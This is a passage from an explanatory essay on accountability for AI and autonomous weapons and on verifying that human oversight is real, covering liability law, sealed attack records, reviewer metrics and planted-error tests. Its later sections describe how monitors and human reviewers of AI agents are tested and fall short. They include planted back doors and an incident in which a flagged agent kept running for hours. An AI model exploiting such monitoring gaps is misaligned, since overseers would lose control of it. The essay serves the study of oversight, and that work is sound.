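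One proposed model for sharing liability comes from English asbestos cases. Several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and nobody could prove whose fibres had caused a worker's cancer. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament changed the rule within months so that victims could claim the full sum from any responsible employer. Parliament's version is better for someone injured by an AI system, because she doesn't have to track down the software developer, the data supplier and the clerk's employer separately. But the asbestos employers had all breached a duty, and the model wouldn't help if nobody had done wrong.

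### What a court would have to prove

The legal routes differ in who can be held responsible and what has to be proved. All of them are existing law except war torts, which the American law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed.

| Route | Who answers | What somebody has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| War crime | An individual | A serious breach of IHL, generally with intent and knowledge |
| Command responsibility | A superior | A subordinate's crime, effective control over the subordinate, that the superior knew or should have known, and a failure to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it |
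| State responsibility | A state | Conduct attributable to the state, and a breach of its international obligations |
| War tort (proposed) | A state | In the broader version, an act in armed conflict that harmed civilians |
| EU product liability | Usually the manufacturer | A defect, damage, and a causal link between them |

Suppose the tank hunter kills the bulldozer driver. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a person generally intends a result only if she means to cause it or knows that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A commander who expects one wrongful attack every ten missions knows only that one may happen on this mission. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required only recklessness for unlawful attacks on civilians, and under that standard a commander who ignored a known building site might be guilty. National law can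 require even less than recklessness, as Arizona's charge of negligent homicide did.

Command responsibility makes a superior answer for crimes that her subordinates commit, and its "should have known" standard is easier to prove than intent. But a weapon can't commit a crime. If an operator deliberately sends the tank hunter against workers and his commander ignores it, the doctrine applies as it would with any other weapon. If no person committed a crime, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish. Lawyers could extend the doctrine to machines by analogy, but that would be a new rule, and courts are rightly reluctant to convict people under rules that didn't exist when they acted.

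A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Its armed forces are part of it, so their conduct counts as its own even when they exceed their orders. But a breach can be hard to prove. If the commander took every feasible precaution and the weapon still mistook a bulldozer for a tank, the attack may have been lawful, in which case the state owes no reparation on this basis. Victims also depend heavily on governments to pursue their claims. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi crimes sue it.

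Crootof proposed war torts for such cases. In *War Torts: Accountability for Autonomous Weapons* (2016), she noted that an autonomous weapon might sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone acting intentionally or recklessly. She wanted states to answer for such serious violations of IHL under a new body of law, much like the modern tort law that developed to deal with the accidents of the Industrial Revolution. In *War Torts* (2022), she proposed that states pay for civilian harm in armed conflict even if the act was lawful. The bulldozer driver's family would then have to prove only that the attack killed him. A rich state might treat the payments as a running cost. States would also have to agree to the scheme first, which seems unlikely when they couldn't even agree to negotiate a treaty on the weapons.

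The EU has gone much further for civilian products. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. Since few people could prove a fault in a neural network, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions.

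Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. If a defective self-driving car hits a pedestrian while its safety driver watches television, the manufacturer can't reduce the pedestrian's claim by blaming the driver. It can only try to recover some of the money from the driver afterwards, where national law allows. A court may still reduce the claim if the pedestrian was also at fault.

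The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. A developer could therefore be liable under it for an agent that wipes a family's photographs, but not for one that wipes a company's customer database. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so the man whose loan the clerk refused in four seconds gets no compensation under it.

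### What a named person adds

Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control over weapons to serve as an "accountability attractor", and Stop Killer Robots likewise says in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. But a person named on a duty roster attracts blame whether or not they had any control.

Blame can be easiest to assign when a person has the least influence. Chiodo and colleagues point out that if a bank clerk can only accept or reject the software's finished result, her contribution is obvious. If she works through the case with the software, answering its questions, she has more influence, but it is harder to tell which answer led to the harm. They call this trade-off unavoidable. It is a serious problem for finding one culprit, but less so for holding the bank liable, because the bank employs the clerk and chose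 the software.

Blaming only the operator also gives a company the wrong incentive. Suppose a second employee in every test car costs a company €2 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a fatal crash from 20 to 5 per cent. If the company has to pay €20 million for a death, removing the second employee adds €3 million a year to its expected costs, which is more than the €2 million it saves. If only the driver answers for the death, the company keeps the full saving. The threat of prison may make the driver more careful, but she can't hire a second employee. Matthias later came to see the problem largely as one of corporate power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

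Naming a human in the loop strengthens accountability only if she could have prevented the harm and the people who set her working conditions also have to answer for them. Otherwise, naming her makes blame easier to assign and may weaken accountability by ending the search for others responsible too early. For example, a company that names the safety driver of a self-driving car could also name the manager who decided that one person in the car was enough.

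## How can anyone check that human control is real?

A company or an army can easily name a person in the loop in a document, but showing that this person decides anything is much harder, because the same machine can usually run without them. A coding agent that waits for approval may stop waiting after the user changes one setting. An armed drone that attacks only on an operator's command may need only new software to choose its own targets.

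Inspectors therefore learn little about human control from the hardware. They would learn more from the code, but Altmann points out in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that armed forces would find such an inspection far too intrusive and could upload a different version soon afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann thought in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that a state could hardly hide the large-scale testing that powerful autonomous weapons need. But evidence of such testing would show only that a weapon can act alone, not who decided on a particular attack.

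### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A briefing note that UNODA published places these legal reviews in the procurement phase, when states also specify how people and the machine will interact. This timing is good because a lawyer can still demand changes. For the air-defence battery, she could ask whether the screen shows civilian flights and whether the ban on firing over the town still works when the data link fails.

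A favourable review shows that the state's own lawyers thought soldiers could use the weapon lawfully, but not how a tired crew will use it. States carry out the reviews themselves and needn't publish them, so outsiders have to take the results on trust. A software update can also make a review out of date.

### Testing the person and the machine together

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a research seminar, holds that oversight is limited by how detectable errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work. Testers can measure each of these separately.

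Suppose testers feed the battery simulated flights before it enters service, including civilian aircraft that the software mistakes for shells. An expert with unlimited time can recognise 90 per cent of these mistakes from the screen. The operators spot 70 per cent of the recognisable ones in the time they have, and their stop command prevents the shot in 80 per cent of those cases. The operators therefore prevent 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about half, of the wrongful shots. More training could raise the 70 per cent, but it can't help with the 10 per cent of mistakes that even the expert can't recognise from the screen.

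A trial like this may not predict how operators will behave once the system is in service. During the trial, they know that testers are watching, and they haven't yet spent six months with a machine that is nearly always right. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks, and that research on how people oversee AI in real settings is only beginning. An organisation therefore has to repeat the test after the system enters service.

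### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann wanted a treaty that requires a human decision for every attack, with narrow exceptions for defences against incoming projectiles. Since inspectors can't confirm beforehand that a weapon will obey this rule, the two proposed a way to check afterwards:

1. The operator's console records the video and data she saw, her commands, and a view of her hands on the controls. The record also identifies her and the commander who answers for the attack.
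2. When she orders the attack, software computes a hash of the record, which is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered even one bit. A "glass box", whose hardware and software are open to inspectors, stores the hash with the time.
3. A second glass box on the weapon logs the moment of firing and receives the console's code.
4. The state keeps the record. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the codes, from which nobody can reconstruct what happened.
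5. Months later, the inspectors can ask for the record of a particular attack and compute its hash again.

If the hashes match, nobody has changed the record since the attack, and the time stamps show whether the order came before the shot. Altmann adds that inspectors could pick attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those in which a weapon reacted faster than a person could or a swarm split into more groups than its operators could control.

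The hash can't show that the original recording was genuine. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. A soldier could also press the button whenever a computer prompted him to, and the codes would still match. The video would at least show what he saw and how long he looked, so it could expose the most obvious rubber-stamping. A state could also keep some weapons out of the scheme. Altmann wrote in 2024 that the scheme still needed development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat.

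The scheme assumes a person in the loop, but it could be adapted to a commander in the outer loop by storing a hash of the limits she sets (the search area, the hours and the permitted targets) before launch. No one could then change the limits after a bad strike without being detected, though the hash wouldn't show that the limits were sensible.

### Review times and override rates

Many organisations already have cheaper evidence in their logs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes a framework for software security, recommends comparing the time reviewers take with the time available, and how often they override the machine with its measured error rate. If loan software is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and a clerk has confirmed 2,000 recommendations in a row, she has probably approved about 100 errors. Mitchell and colleagues would also look for changes over time, such as reviews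 that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated.

These figures are better for detecting bad review than for confirming good review. A reviewer who rejects recommendations at random can match the expected override rate, as in the example of the 1,000 strikes. Green notes that some official guidance treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of meaningful oversight, although studies show that people's overrides often make decisions worse. Staff who know that managers are timing them can also inflate their review times by leaving a file open while they read their email.

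*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to preserve control but weaken it in practice. It recommends examining the quality of overrides and whether reviewers were able to change the outcome. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies trace each defect in AI-generated work and record whether a person had reviewed the work, and whether the defect was found during the review, afterwards, or only once the product was in use.

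Tracing defects shows how reviewers handle real errors, but only errors that somebody eventually finds. A bank may never learn that an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. After an air strike, there may be nobody on the ground who can establish who was killed.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Testers who plant errors know how many there are to find. Airports use this method to test the screeners who search X-ray images of luggage. In threat image projection, software adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 per cent of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was planted, and if so she examines the bag again without it. The planted images also help to keep screeners alert, because people are less likely to spot things that rarely appear.

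The best evidence on whether the scores predict how well screeners find real threats comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). They analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport had seen over four years. They compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had almost 50 per cent higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found only 79 per cent of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted images. The scores are therefore useful for comparing screeners, but they overstate how many real threats each one would catch.

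One reason may be that some planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested 83 screeners and found that a threat was easier to spot when it lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, as it did in about one image in six. Without this effect, the miss rate at the airport would have risen only from 11.7 to an estimated 12.8 per cent.

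Scoring individuals fairly requires a lot of data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7 in the earlier years, which is enough to compare groups. If someone could lose her job over a score, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9, which took an average of 481 images. More images were needed as scores improved, because it is hard to distinguish good screeners from very good ones with a test that nearly everyone passes. Timing also matters, since detection fell after only ten minutes under a high workload in a study cited by CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre.

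*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies adopt the method for the agents that do their research. Testers would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many get past both the monitoring software and the human reviewers. American clinical laboratories must already do something similar, processing samples whose known results are withheld from them alongside samples from real patients. Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested monitoring software from Anthropic and OpenAI with planted failures. As of November 2026, nobody had published a comparable test of the human safety reviewers who check what the software flags. At Anthropic, these reviewers examine about 50 of the roughly 100,000 transcripts flagged each week, so they would miss most of them even if they never made a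 mistake.

### Thirty out of fifty

Suppose an army plants 50 unlawful recommendations among the real ones that a strike officer reviews, with a safeguard that keeps the planted ones from reaching a weapon. If she rejects 30 of the 50, her measured catch rate is 60 per cent.

With only 50 trials, chance has a large influence on the result. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 46 to 74 per cent. If 100 of the next 1,000 recommendations are unlawful, she might approve from 26 to 54 of them. Narrowing the margin to 5 points either way would take about 370 planted errors. If the army plants one in every 50 recommendations and she spends five minutes on each recommendation, she will need about 208 hours to reach 50 planted errors and more than 1,500 hours to reach 370. Pooling the results of several officers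 is faster, but the average can hide an officer who catches almost nothing.

The 60 per cent also means little unless testers know how often she rejects sound recommendations. If she rejects 60 per cent of those too, she is doing no better than someone who rejects recommendations at random. This can be hard to measure. Buser and colleagues couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate for airport screeners, because screeners also reject many bags for ordinary reasons such as too much liquid.

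Her average may not show a decline during the shift. She could have caught 18 of the 20 errors planted in the first hour but only 12 of the 30 planted later, a fall from 90 to 40 per cent. The army would need to know this before deciding how long her shifts should be.

Planted errors also have to resemble the machine's real ones. If the testers always label a school as a barracks, the reviewer's score is little evidence of whether she would notice that the software has confused a man with his cousin. Testers also can't plant a kind of error that nobody has thought of. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how well reviewers detect real errors, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Screeners who only ever encounter fictional threats may also get into the habit of assuming that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it hasn't planted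 anything. This is one reason airports still need covert tests with real items.

### Green's proposal

Green wants government agencies to prove that oversight works before they use an algorithm. An agency would first have to justify in writing why the decision should involve an algorithm at all. He would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the software became. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given what is at stake. A trustworthy algorithm could make most routine decisions under fixed rules, but an untrustworthy one would have no part in decisions that require a lot of discretion. In cases between these, people would decide alone unless experiments showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

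The agency would then test the oversight it proposes, first on members of the public, who are cheap and quick to recruit, and then on the professionals who would do the job. It could adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that people could oversee it, and it would have to keep monitoring their oversight afterwards. Finally, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

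Requiring a test of people and algorithm together before deployment puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants the system, which also has the data and staff to run the test. Green surveyed government policies and found none that required such a test.

It would also force agencies to define what the person is supposed to achieve. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computed risk score in sentencing as long as the score didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score that can never change a sentence is useless. Testing how well judges oversee such a score would require first deciding when they should follow it.

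Green's proposal is harder to apply to weapons. No army will submit targeting software to a city council, but a parliamentary committee or an inspectorate with security clearance could examine the test results in private. Tests on the public may also be a poor way to predict how professionals will behave, since the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. Decisions about weapons should therefore rest on Green's second round of tests, which is done on the professionals themselves.

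### Making oversight better

If reviewers do badly, their institution can redesign the job. Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from research on automation and add some of their own.

| Remedy | What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The reviewer records her own view before she sees the machine's | Experiments found less overreliance, but users may dislike it |
| Better displays | The agent presents a finished piece of work as one set of changes, with the points that need judgement marked | Mixed, since explanations can make people trust wrong advice more |
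| Rotation and breaks | Reviewers switch tasks before their attention fades | Research on fatigue and vigilance supports it, mostly from other jobs |
| Practice without the machine | Reviewers regularly do the underlying task themselves | Follows from research on skill loss, with no direct test on people who oversee agents |

Mitchell and colleagues didn't test the package. Two of their own ideas are even newer. One is to track whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, and the other is to check whether an agent's writing gets smoother and more confident as its reviewer tires.

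Friction has the best support, but it can't help a reviewer who, like the loan clerk, sees only a score. Training alone is less promising, because the studies Green cites found that it reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Planted errors may improve review as well as measure it, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends them partly to keep reviewers in the habit of checking.

### Cost, secrecy and speed

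Checking human control costs money, mainly for reviewers' time, but measurement can also save money by showing which systems are much cheaper to oversee. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. That is a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks, which a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have missed. For weapons, Altmann expects sealed records to add negligible cost, because armed forces already record their remotely controlled attacks.

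Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Hashes protect military information during the fighting, but a state with something to hide can still refuse to hand over the record later. Refusal would be suspicious, but only a treaty could attach consequences to it. For companies, which also have secrets, Pistillo and colleagues recommend confidential reports to government that independent assessors check. They note that in the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far, most of the decisive evidence was redacted. Reviewers also have reason to want privacy, because an employer could use data about their attention to discipline them. An employer that wants honest results could report them by team and use them to schedule breaks before using them to judge anyone.

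One objection is that some decisions must be made too quickly to wait for a person, let alone a person who is being tested. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* responds that people should decide beforehand which actions the machine may take without waiting for approval, and audit a sample of them afterwards. These actions must be reversible, such as disconnecting an infected computer from a network. Any other action requires a person's approval or is unavailable to the machine.

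That answer suits software better than guns, whose shots can't be reversed. If the battery's operator has no time to check anything, testing her vigilance is pointless. The army should instead test the limits the commander has set, by running the battery against simulated traffic that includes an unannounced medical helicopter.

Even when a machine's actions are reversible, somebody has to stop it before the damage spreads, and organisations can measure how long that takes. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which software flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped.
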